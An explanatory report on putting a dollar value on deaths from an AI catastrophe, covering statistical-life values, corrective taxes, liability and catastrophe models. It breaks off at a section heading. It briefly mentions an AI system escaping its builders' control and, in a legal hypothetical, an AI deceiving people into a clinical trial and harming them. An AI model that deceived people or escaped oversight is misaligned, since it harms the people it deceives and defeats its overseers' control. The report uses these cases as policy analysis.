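# Putting a dollar value on deaths from an AI catastrophe

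## The question and the quantities involved

To decide whether a safety measure such as a guard rail or an air-quality rule is worth its cost, government economists put a dollar value on the deaths it would prevent. In the United States that value is roughly $10 million per death. The practice began with ordinary hazards such as road crashes and pollution, but over the past two decades some economists and lawyers have applied it to much larger ones, including the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) kills a large share of humanity (a global catastrophe) or everyone (extinction).

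The jurist Richard Posner made value-of-life arguments about catastrophes in 2004, and Jason Matheny made them about human extinction in 2007. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has since applied the same reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which models how much of its income a society should give up to lower the risk. He considers two kinds of disaster. People could use AI to make a weapon, such as a virus far worse than smallpox, or an AI system more capable than its builders could escape their control. Neither has happened, so nobody can measure the size of the harm from past records.

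### Why anyone needs the figure

A factory that fills a town with smoke sells its goods at a price that covers coal and wages but not the harm to its neighbours' lungs. Economists call this harm an external cost, or negative externality. Arthur Pigou, who analysed the problem in 1920, argued that a tax could correct it. Such a tax, called a corrective or Pigouvian tax, equals the harm that an activity does to others. If each tonne of smoke does $100 of harm, the factory pays $100 a tonne in tax, so it will clean up whenever cleaning costs less than that.

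Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI. Developers profit from building more powerful systems but do not take the possible catastrophe into account when deciding what to release and how fast to scale up. Part of the reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for a firm whose assets are less than what it might owe. Any harm beyond that point costs the firm nothing. Competition adds to the problem. Jones told Gilson (2026) that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that slowing down alone would change little and so keeps racing, though all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, argues in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics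 of human extinction* (2026), that safety work also benefits rivals, other countries and later generations, none of whom pay for it. He concludes that the social benefit of reducing the risk exceeds the private benefit to whoever reduces it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would rather use liability, which makes a company pay for harm after it happens, than a tax. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) points out that a government can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne because each tonne's contribution to climate damage is fairly clear. It is much harder to see how much one decision by an AI company adds to the risk, but the harm, if it comes, should be easier to trace to a particular system. However, nobody can collect damages for a true catastrophe, because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts would no longer be working.

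Weil therefore proposes to charge companies for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into joining it, and causes 100 of them $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $2 billion, and each plaintiff would receive a further $20 million. So the jury has to put a dollar value on a disaster that did not occur. Weil concedes that this is hard, though a jury that has seen how the system failed knows more than a regulator did beforehand. He adds that any programme to reduce AI risk, whether through rules, subsidies or charity, rests at least implicitly on a similar estimate.

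Even a good estimate would not make a tax work perfectly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that Pigouvian taxes fall short of the best outcome because people hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They prefer to have a regulator choose between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then use any trial results to approve or withdraw the system. That regulator still has to weigh the harm against the benefits.

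### Expected damage

The basic calculation has three parts:

expected damage = change in probability × number of deaths × value per death

The last term is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Suppose the water supply in a town of 10,000 people gives each resident a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. On average one resident will die, and the death is called "statistical" because nobody knows whose it will be. If each resident would pay up to $1,000 for a filter that removes the danger, the VSL is $10 million.

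Nobody in the town has put a price on a life. A government must choose before anyone knows who the victim is, so the useful figure is what people will pay to reduce a small risk. Economists can estimate it from surveys and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The sums people would offer or accept when death is certain don't help with this choice. A resident who knew she was about to die would probably offer everything she has to survive, and no sum may be enough to make her accept certain death.

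Official values have risen above $10 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones keeps to $10 million, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

The running case in this report is a hypothetical decision by an AI developer, perhaps to release a model without another round of tests, that adds 1 in 10,000 to the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years. The United States has 340 million people, so the decision causes 34,000 expected American deaths. At $10 million each, the expected damage is $340 billion, or a little over 1 per cent of annual US gross domestic product (GDP). If all 8.2 billion people in the world are counted at the same value, the decision causes 820,000 expected deaths and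 $8.2 trillion in expected damage. Both totals come to $1,000 per person, the same amount each resident of the town would pay for the filter.

The expected 34,000 deaths are a probability-weighted average, not a forecast. The decision kills nobody in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and everyone in the remaining case. The formula treats this gamble as equivalent to the certain loss of 34,000 people, an assumption that many people would dispute.

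The developer's own staff and shareholders would die too, which gives the company some reason to be careful. If the developer has 5,000 employees and a market value of $1 trillion, both invented round numbers, the risk to the employees' lives comes to $5 million at the same VSL, and the risk of losing the whole company comes to $100 million. Together that is little more than a thousandth of one per cent of $8.2 trillion. The people in charge may fear for their own lives more than this sum suggests, but a company that weighs only its own gains and losses will ignore nearly all of the harm.

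### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Writers on AI risk quote dollar figures that differ by a factor of thousands, and they are often measuring different things. The total loss is the value of all the deaths if the catastrophe happens. For Americans alone, 340 million deaths at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion, roughly a hundred times the country's yearly output. Expected damage is the total loss multiplied by how much one decision changes the probability of the catastrophe, which comes to $340 billion in the running case. The total loss is the same whether the decision is reckless or careful, so a regulator cannot use it alone to set a charge for that decision.

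Willingness to pay is the most that people would give up for a given reduction in risk. Jones calculates that an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. That amount is more reasonable than it looks, because the risk is of losing the rest of a life, perhaps forty years or more, and the money would not have to be found in a single year.

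When the risk is small, adding up everyone's willingness to pay gives the expected damage, because the VSL is derived from willingness to pay. The two amounts differ when the risk is large, since people cannot pay more than they have. They also differ when the sum covers the whole world, because most people are poorer than Americans and would pay less for the same safety. The damage is $8.2 trillion if every life is counted at the American value, which is more than the world's population would pay.

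How much to spend depends on how much risk the money removes, as well as on what removing it is worth. Suppose a $100 billion testing programme would halve the added risk in the running case. Americans value that reduction at $170 billion, so the programme is worth funding. A second $100 billion would halve the remaining risk, but that gain is worth only $85 billion, so the right budget is $100 billion, even though Americans would pay $340 billion to eliminate the risk. If the first programme removed only a tenth of the risk, a gain worth $34 billion, the right budget would be zero. If the developer could instead remove all of the risk by waiting three months at a cost of $5 billion, then $5 billion would be enough.

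In Jones's model, the best level of spending depends separately on willingness to pay and on how effective the spending is. If he lowers the assumed AI risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and changes nothing else, the best level of spending falls to zero, even though each American would still pay about $10,000 to avoid a 0.1 per cent risk if a life is valued at $10 million.

| Quantity in the running case | Americans only | Everyone alive |
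|---|---|---|
| Total loss if everyone dies | $3.4 quadrillion | $82 quadrillion |
| Expected damage of the decision | $340 billion | $8.2 trillion |
| Willingness to pay to undo the decision | about $340 billion | less than $8.2 trillion, because most people are poorer than Americans |
| Optimal spending | from zero up to $340 billion, depending on what the money achieves | from zero up to $8.2 trillion, on the same condition |

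A corrective tax should be based on expected damage, minus the small share the developer already bears. A safety budget should be based on optimal spending and should not exceed willingness to pay.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

The formula counts only deaths. If people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to AI systems, the expected damage by this method is zero, which few would accept. The formula also leaves out the ruined economy that survivors of a global catastrophe would live with. Leigh's lecture cites work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who found that disasters can cost far more than the expected fall in consumption suggests, especially when lost lives are valued along with lost output. Faivre and Cen add the cost of fear and society's response to it, which arises even if no catastrophe occurs.

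For all these reasons, $340 billion is too low. For extinction, though, lost output adds less to the total than one might expect, because no survivors would go without the goods and what a person will pay to stay alive already reflects the consumption she expects to enjoy. Adding the future incomes of the dead to the value of their lives would count much of the same loss twice.

The choice of probability can cause the opposite error. The Australian Treasury lecture reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answers put the chance of a very bad long-run outcome at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The questions concerned human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Multiplying those percentages by 8.2 billion deaths therefore counts as dead an unknown number of people who would be alive but powerless. The running case's probability of 1 in 10,000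 covers extinction only.

### The choices behind the number

The $340 billion depends on a series of choices, which an analyst makes in roughly this order:

1. What is a small risk of death worth? With the $14.2 million of the U.S. Department of Transportation in place of $10 million, the American figure rises to about $483 billion.
2. Does that price still hold when one event kills everyone? People reveal it in situations where their families and their society would outlive them.
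3. AI may also save lives and raise incomes, and the decision that adds the risk may bring those gains closer. The analyst has to decide whether to subtract them.
4. Counting everyone alive instead of Americans multiplies the result by 24.
5. If people not yet born count as well, the 8.2 billion now living may be a small part of the total.
6. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later harms receive less weight. At 3 to 5 per cent, the range that Leigh gives as common in economics, a death ten years from now has between 61 and 74 per cent of the weight of a death today. A death five centuries away has almost none.
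7. The probability is an assumption here, and expected damage moves in exact proportion to it. At 1 in 1,000 the American figure is $3.4 trillion.
8. Someone then has to turn the result into policy. A tax needs a unit that officials can count, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing graphics processors, the chips that run AI systems. For a budget, the missing piece is an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes.

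## Choosing a dollar value for a small risk of death

The running case uses a value of $10 million per death, a round figure within the wide range of official US values, from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. Nobody sells a small reduction in the risk of death by itself, so economists infer its price from pay in dangerous jobs, purchases of safety equipment and surveys.

### How economists estimate the value

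Most of the evidence comes from wages. If two jobs differed only in danger, employers would have to pay more to fill the riskier one, and the extra pay would show how much workers require to accept the extra risk. Economists call studies of this extra pay hedonic wage studies.

Take two occupations with invented numbers. Warehouse workers earn $50,000 a year, and 4 in every 100,000 die at work each year. Roofers earn $54,000, and 14 in every 100,000 die. The extra risk is 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. Dividing the whole $4,000 pay gap by that risk would give $40 million, which is too high, because roofers also need more training, work in bad weather and suffer more injuries that do not kill. With data on thousands of workers in many occupations, a statistician can estimate how much pay goes with each of those differences. Suppose they account for $3,000. The premium for the risk of death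 is then $1,000:

VSL = $1,000 ÷ (14/100,000 − 4/100,000) = $10 million

Small errors in the inputs change the estimate a lot. If the other differences account for only $2,500, the VSL is $15 million. If instead the true gap in death rates is half as large, the VSL is $20 million. Random errors in the death rates weaken the measured link between danger and pay, which usually lowers the estimate. People who dislike danger avoid roofing, which also lowers the estimate because roofers' pay then reflects the preferences of those who mind danger least. Workers who underestimate the risk, or who have no better offer, may accept it for no extra pay. The estimate is too high when dangerous jobs require skills that the data do not record.

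Purchases are harder to interpret. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives smoke detectors as one example. Suppose a detector costs $10 a year and lowers the owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in 200,000. Anyone who buys it for that reason values the risk reduction at $2 million or more per expected death prevented, but she might have been willing to pay five times as much. Resources' *Ignoring the Benefits of Air Pollution Regulations* mentions people who buy safer, more expensive cars. Those cars may also be larger and more comfortable, so the extra money may not be for safety alone.

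Researchers can also survey people directly. In EPA's example, they ask what people would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and an average answer of $100 gives a VSL of $10 million. But respondents never have to pay, and few people have a good sense of such small probabilities. Someone who would pay $100 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 may offer the same $100 for one twice as large, which implies a VSL of only $5 million.

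Any of these methods can also produce an absurd result, such as a finding that dangerous jobs pay less than safe ones. A researcher who gets that result will probably suspect the data and try again, and a journal is unlikely to publish it. An equally large error in the other direction looks like a strong result, so it is more likely to be published. This publication bias raises the average published estimate.

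EPA's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) derives its default value from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, ranging from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. Two estimates that Moore and Viscusi published in 1988 differ by a factor of almost three. The 21 estimates based on wages average $11.7 million, and the five based on surveys average $6.2 million. None of the 26 is negative or close to zero, though errors large enough to produce this spread should produce one or two that are. The absence of such estimates is consistent with publication bias but doesn't prove it, because some of the spread may reflect real differences between the groups of people studied.

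### The values in official use

The U.S. Department of Transportation publishes its $14.2 million value without a range, while the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) includes one. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. The three HHS values are based on a literature review by Robinson and Hammitt, which found suitable estimates between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. HHS took the midpoint of that range as its central value, then raised all three values to account for later prices and incomes.

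EPA's default value of a statistical life is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, or roughly $11.8 million in 2025 dollars. The agency has been working on a replacement since at least 2010, when it proposed a method for combining more than 80 newer studies. Its web page, last updated in January 2026, still lists the default as $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, the same value before adjusting for inflation.

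| Source of the value | Low | Central | High | Prices of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Transportation | – | $14.2 million | – | 2025 |
| HHS, for risks in 2026 | $6.6 million | $14.1 million | $21.5 million | 2025 |
| EPA | – | $10.7 million | – | 2022 |
| UK, per road death | – | £2.4 million (about $3.0 million) | – | 2023 |

The British counterpart of the VSL is the value of a prevented fatality. The UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending, *Green Book 2026*, defines it as the value of a small change in risk and refers analysts to a Department for Transport data book for the number. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* lists £2,411,659 per road death in Great Britain. The figure is in 2023 prices, despite the title. The American transport value for the same year was $13.2 million, more than four times as much.

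Income explains part of the gap. British GDP per person was about 60 per cent of the American figure in 2023, and scaling $13.2 million by that ratio gives $7.9 million. Much of the rest probably comes from the method, because the American transport value is based on wage studies and the British one on a survey. TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a report from a British transport research company, traces the survey evidence to work that Carthy and colleagues published in 1999. In EPA's list, the surveys give values about half as large as the wage studies do, and halving $7.9 million leaves about $4 million. This crude adjustment brings the two countries' values fairly close together.

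The British figure is also made up differently. In the UK government's breakdown for 2012, about two-thirds of the value per death was for human costs such as pain and grief, and nearly all the rest was for lost output. TRL argues that the output part is too low for young casualties because it ignores how earnings rise over a career. The human-cost part comes from surveys, which fits poorly with the Green Book's advice to use surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is missing. The Department for Transport has told Parliament that it is reviewing the figure, in an answer republished on the site Parallel Parliament.

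### What US agencies changed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and PM2.5 (particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across). Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when EPA released the economic analysis for a rule on gas-burning turbines. According to an email described in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026), the change will apply to every proposal from EPA's air office, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants.

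EPA says it stopped putting a dollar value on the health effects of these pollutants because its earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision" about them. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* quotes the agency as promising to quantify emissions until it trusts its models enough to value the effects again. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, responded to the coverage by saying that the agency "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits", but Health Policy Watch points out that the turbine rule contains no analysis of health benefits. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes EPA's reasoning and notes that the agency had used these peer-reviewed methods for decades.

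The value of a statistical life (VSL) did not change. EPA's objection is mainly to the estimate of how many deaths the pollution causes. A regulator could make the same objection more strongly to any dollar figure for AI extinction, because there are no past records to base it on. But the analysis still counts a rule's costs in dollars, so leaving out a benefit because it has no dollar value in practice treats it as zero.

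An executive order of January 2025 also required the White House budget office to withdraw the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the manual that all agencies follow in cost-benefit analysis. HHS now uses the 2003 edition. Despite these changes, HHS and the Department of Transportation both published new values in March 2026 as part of their routine updates.

### A value per life or per year of life

A VSL puts the same amount on the death of a child of 5 and of a man of 85. The alternative is to value each year of life lost. HHS derives the value of a life-year from the VSL and the prospects of a 40-year-old, because 40 is the average age in the studies behind its VSL. A 40-year-old American can expect 40.7 more years. HHS gives later years less weight, and at a discount rate of 3 per cent those years count for as much as 23.1 years lived now:

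value of a life-year = $14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000

At a discount rate of 7 per cent the divisor falls to 13.7 and the value rises to $1.03 million.

At $611,000 per discounted year of life, the death of a ten-year-old with about 69 years left is valued at roughly $18 million, and the death of an 80-year-old with nine years left at less than $5 million. For a hazard that kills mostly old people, such as air pollution, counting life-years instead of lives can therefore make the total several times smaller.

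The choice between the VSL and life-year methods makes little difference when an event kills people of all ages. The life-year method gives higher values for children and lower ones for the old, but these differences nearly cancel because the two methods are set to agree at about age 40, the age of the average American. In a rough calculation using the current US age distribution, the life-year total is within 10 per cent of the VSL total. The choice would matter more for a catastrophe that killed mainly one age group, such as an engineered virus that spared the young.

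EPA recommends against using life-years as the default because the method assumes that every year of life has the same value. Older people have fewer years left, but they may value each one more. Studies disagree about how the VSL changes with age. Several wage studies find that it rises until middle age and then falls, while others find no pattern or a steady rise. One survey found that willingness to pay was 20 per cent lower among people aged 70 and over, but the difference was not statistically significant.

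Children earn no wages and cannot sensibly answer questions about payment, so any value for them depends on what adults would pay. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value people under 18 at twice the adult VSL, up to about $26 million according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. It withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026. The commission said the higher value had artificially inflated benefits and exposed its rules to legal challenge, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CPSC Reverses Methodology to Measure Benefits of Safety Regulations*. About 73 million Americans are under 18, so doubling their value would raise the running case's American total from $340 billion to about $413 billion.

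Another variant adjusts each year for health, so that a year of serious illness counts as less than a full year. A British minister put the UK value of a quality-adjusted year at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). HHS uses $726,000 per quality-adjusted year at a 3 per cent discount rate, which is about six times the UK figure after adjusting for inflation.

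### Updating for inflation and income

The VSL rises with prices, and it also rises because richer people will pay more for safety. Robinson, Baxter and Raich (2021), in *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation*, cover both adjustments for HHS. The calculation has this form:

new VSL = old VSL × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new real income ÷ old real income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income (income adjusted for inflation) rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 1 means the VSL grows in proportion to real income, while at 0.4 a 10 per cent rise in real income raises the VSL by about 4 per cent.

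Consumer prices rose by about 40 per cent between 2012 and 2025, which alone would have raised the U.S. Department of Transportation's value from $9.1 million to roughly $12.8 million. Growth in real income raised it a further 11 per cent, to $14.2 million.

HHS assumes an income elasticity of 1 and income growth of 1.117 per cent a year, so its central value reaches $15.6 million (in 2025 dollars) by 2035. EPA has used elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0 in past analyses. The HHS figure for 2035 would be $14.6 million with an elasticity of 0.40 and $14.1 million with 0.08. The choice of elasticity changes the result by about a tenth over the ten years of the running case.

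The choice of income elasticity would matter much more if AI made people very rich. A tenfold rise in real income would lift a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14 million to $140 million with an elasticity of 1, but only to $35 million at 0.40 and to less than $17 million at 0.08. Economists estimate these elasticities from ordinary differences in income, which are a poor guide to what people ten times richer would pay to reduce their risk of death.

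EPA's scientific advisers support adjusting the value per death for income growth over time but not for differences in income among people alive today. A rule that protects a rich suburb therefore uses the same value as one that protects a poor town. Whether the value should also be the same across countries is a separate dispute.

### Whether a dreaded death deserves a premium

People may pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid dying in an accident, because cancer often involves a long illness and is especially dreaded. EPA calls the extra amount a cancer differential. In a 2010 white paper, EPA judged the evidence strong enough to include one, but its 2024 guidelines still apply the same VSL to nearly all deaths. According to the guidelines, EPA's advisers think research supports adjusting only for the timing of a risk, meaning later income growth and delay before death. Analysts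 can test other adjustments as alternatives to the main estimate.

EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people see it, including whether it is catastrophic, involuntary, new, man-made and uncontrollable. AI extinction would be all of these for most people, so a higher value for avoiding it is plausible. Roofers chose their jobs and receive extra pay for the danger, which is not true of most people whom AI puts at risk. But EPA finds no consensus on how much voluntariness and control change the value, or on whether they raise or lower it, and it does not support a specific adjustment for catastrophes.

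A premium could also count the same loss twice. Someone who says she would pay extra to prevent a catastrophe may be thinking of her children, her country or the future of humanity. An analyst who values those losses separately should not also include them in the VSL. Part of the cancer premium is for months of suffering, which a sudden extinction might not involve. The best default on present evidence is to add no premium, then repeat the calculation with a doubled VSL to see how much the answer depends on that choice.

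### The running case at official values

EPA's rules typically change individual risks by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, so the risk of 1 in 10,000 per person in the running case is within the range where agencies use the VSL. The table applies the official values to 34,000 expected deaths among Americans and 820,000 worldwide, with no premium or discounting.

| Value per expected death | Per person exposed | Americans only | Everyone alive |
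|---|---|---|---|
| UK, about $3.0 million | $300 | $102 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| HHS low, $6.6 million | $660 | $224 billion | $5.4 trillion |
| HHS central, $14.1 million | $1,410 | $479 billion | $11.6 trillion |
| HHS high, $21.5 million | $2,150 | $731 billion | $17.6 trillion |

The high HHS value is 3.3 times the low one, a bigger difference than doubling the value for dread or for children would make. If the British value is included, the highest value is about seven times the lowest. The running case keeps its value of $10 million, which is between the low and central HHS values. Readers who prefer the central value can multiply the running case's results by 1.41.

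## From small risks to the death of everyone

At the running case's $10 million per death, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be valued at $3.4 quadrillion. But economists measure that rate from people's pay and purchases, which reflect small risks and don't show what anyone would give up to avoid certain death. The rate may therefore not hold for large risks.

Martin and Pindyck do the same multiplication in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020 working paper, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2021) and get about $3 quadrillion. They put the present value of US output over the next 40 years at roughly $800 trillion. Because a country cannot pay nearly four times what it will produce, they conclude that adding up individual values overstates what a society would pay when very many lives are at stake.

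### Where the rate breaks down

A woman who earns $85,000 a year, spends all of it and expects to live another 40 years has $3.4 million to spend over the rest of her life, ignoring interest. At $10 million per expected death, removing a 0.01 per cent risk of death is worth $1,000 to her, about four days' income. Removing a 1 per cent risk is worth $100,000, or 3 per cent of her lifetime total. At the same rate, removing a 50 per cent risk is worth $5 million, which is more than she will ever have to spend.

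Her wealth therefore caps her willingness to pay, but not her willingness to accept, because somebody else would be paying her. As death becomes more likely, she has less chance of enjoying the money, so she needs more of it. If death is certain, no sum can compensate her, unless she cares a great deal about what her heirs receive.

To calculate how fast the two amounts diverge, economists need a formula for how much a person gains from consumption and from being alive.

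### Turning a death into lost consumption

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper than his study of spending, uses a standard formula for the satisfaction, or utility, that a person gets from a year in which she consumes c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − gamma) ÷ (1 − gamma)

Gamma, the risk-aversion coefficient, sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if gamma is 1 and quarters it if gamma is 2. Macroeconomists mostly use values of 1 or more. When gamma equals 1, the formula becomes u(c) = ū + log c.

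Jones sets the utility of death at zero. He could have chosen another number, but with death at zero, a year of life must have positive utility, or people would prefer to be dead. If gamma is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life has a utility of −1 unless a constant is added. Jones adds the constant ū (u-bar) to make the utility positive.

The value of a year of life, as a multiple of that year's consumption, is then:

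v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the utility a person loses by losing the year. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one more dollar, converts this loss to dollars, and then dividing by c converts the dollars to years of consumption.

To estimate v, Jones divides a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old by the 40 more years that person might live, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so the ratio is 6.25, which he rounds to 6. He then chooses ū to match, which gives 6 if gamma is 1 and 7 if gamma is 2. The ratio is rough, because discounting later years at 3 per cent, as HHS does for its life-year values, would raise the yearly value to about $433,000 and the ratio to nearly 11.

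In the running case, a 1-in-10,000 risk of losing every remaining year of life, with each year worth about six years' consumption, is as bad as losing 0.06 per cent of consumption for life. This loss, called the consumption-equivalent value of the risk, is about $25 a year per American. Over 40 years that comes to $1,000 each, so the total for all Americans is again $340 billion.

The ratio v(c) rises as people get richer whenever gamma is 1 or more:

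| Consumption compared with today | v if gamma is 1 | v if gamma is 2 | v if gamma is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Ten times as high | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

A person who has ten times as much gets very little from another dollar, but another year still brings her everything she enjoys, so she will give up a larger share of her consumption to stay alive. The effect is strong when gamma is above 1 because the utility of a year can never exceed ū, however much she consumes. She can get much more utility only by living longer. Jones uses this result to ask how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth.

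The formula makes the VSL rise faster with income than the evidence suggests. If gamma is 2, a 10 per cent rise in consumption raises the VSL by about 23 per cent, and even with gamma at 1 it rises by 12 per cent. HHS assumes 10 per cent, and Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of 5 or 6 per cent, which other economists have shown to be inconsistent with a gamma above 1. This conflict matters little for a risk to people at today's incomes, because ū is chosen to match their VSL, but it matters much more when the formula is used to value lives in a far richer future.

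The formula gives the amounts below for the woman who spends $85,000 a year, with gamma at 2. Her own ratio is $250,000 ÷ $85,000, or about 2.9, because she spends more than Jones's average person. She pays or receives the money in equal yearly amounts over 40 years.

| Risk of death | Risk × $10 million | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
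| 1% | $100,000 | $97,000 | $104,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $773,000 | $1.65 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $2.0 million | no sum is enough |
| 100% | $10 million | $2.5 million | no sum is enough |

At a 1 per cent risk, simple multiplication gives a figure within about 4 per cent of both the most she would pay to avoid the risk and the least she would take to accept it. At 10 per cent, the least she would take is more than twice the most she would pay. Above about 25 per cent, no payment is enough, because her utility from money has an upper limit. With gamma at 1 there is no limit, and she would accept a 50 per cent risk for about $61 million.

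The last row depends heavily on the model. Martin and Pindyck cite work by Hugonnier and colleagues, who used data on the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people to estimate a VSL and a "gunpoint" value, the most a person would pay to avoid certain death. The VSL was $8.4 million and the gunpoint value was only $447,000.

The running case belongs in the first row, since each person's risk is 1 in 10,000 even though everyone would die together. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the $340 billion figure. But $3.4 quadrillion is too high as a price for escaping certain extinction, because if every American were like this woman, together they would pay at most about $860 trillion.

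People who think AI is already likely to kill everyone have less reason to save their money, so they will pay more for each small improvement in their chances of survival. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect. If nobody would be left to inherit, an existing 10 per cent risk of death raises the value a person places on a further small cut by about 11 per cent. The running case's American total would then be about $378 billion.

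### Catastrophes that destroy lives and output

Martin and Pindyck wanted to compare disasters that kill people with disasters that make people poorer. Their model includes a severe recession, which permanently lowers everyone's consumption, and a pandemic, which kills a random share of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. Both occur at random.

They convert each death into an equally bad fall in a living person's consumption. Published estimates of the VSL range from 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, and they use 7. With gamma at 2, a death is then as bad as an 88 per cent fall. Jones's formula uses the same underlying calculation and gives 86 per cent with his ratio of 6. A pandemic that killed 5 per cent of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, would be as bad as a 26 per cent fall in everyone's consumption.

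The next step is to find the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to eliminate each threat. In the milder of two scenarios, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4 per cent of the population, while a recession arrives about every 13 years and lowers consumption by about 12 per cent. With gamma at 3, society would give up around 10 per cent of consumption to eliminate pandemics and 23 per cent to eliminate recessions. In the harsher scenario, the shares are 18 and 31 per cent. Even if the VSL is only 2 or 3 times lifetime consumption, avoiding pandemics is worth 4 to 9 per cent of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018, when the entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

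In the milder scenario, people would pay about 40 per cent less to avoid pandemics if they did not also face the threat of recessions. Recessions make the future poorer, so any given sacrifice of future consumption hurts more, and so does any further loss. An estimate of what people would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe may therefore be too low if it assumes there will be no other disasters.

The model was built for pandemics that leave most people alive. Martin and Pindyck defend using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. Houlden (2021), in *Existential Risk and Pandemic Preparedness Spending*, an honours thesis in economics, added to the model the possibility that a pandemic ends humanity. With his best guesses for the inputs, total willingness to pay to avert pandemics rose by 6 to 10 per cent. Houlden calls the work a numerical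 experiment because most of the inputs are subjective.

### Why the values of averting several catastrophes do not add up

A government that has separate estimates for AI, pandemics and nuclear war cannot add them to get a total budget. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show why in *Averting Catastrophes*, using two disasters that are certain to happen at a future date, each of which would halve consumption. With gamma at 2, people would give up 40 per cent of their consumption, both now and at that date, to avert one disaster while the other remains. They would give up 60 per cent to avert both, rather than 80 per cent, because each further sacrifice is much harder for someone who has already given up 40 per cent.

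For the same reason, an ordinary cost-benefit test can give the wrong answer. Suppose averting either of two disasters is worth 40 per cent of consumption and costs 35 per cent. Each passes the test when considered alone. But once society has paid to avert the first, averting the second is worth only 33 per cent of what remains, so the best policy is to avert only one.

The paper also gives rough numbers for seven real threats: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With gamma at 2, the values of averting each threat alone sum to 46 per cent of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth 34 per cent. With gamma at 4, the sum is 91 per cent and the joint value is 44 per cent. The best set of threats to avert excludes a climate catastrophe at a gamma of 2 but includes it at 4, because high risk aversion gives more weight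 to rare but very large losses. Martin and Pindyck call their inputs speculative. Their formulas also require extreme disasters to be rare enough, a condition that fat-tailed uncertainty about AI might not satisfy.

None of this affects a single decision worth 0.06 per cent of consumption, but it could matter for a regulator who reviews hundreds of such decisions one at a time. In one of the paper's examples, society faces many identical small threats. Removing each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, so each looks worth removing on its own. With gamma at 2, however, society should remove only 17 of them.

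### Posner's $600 trillion

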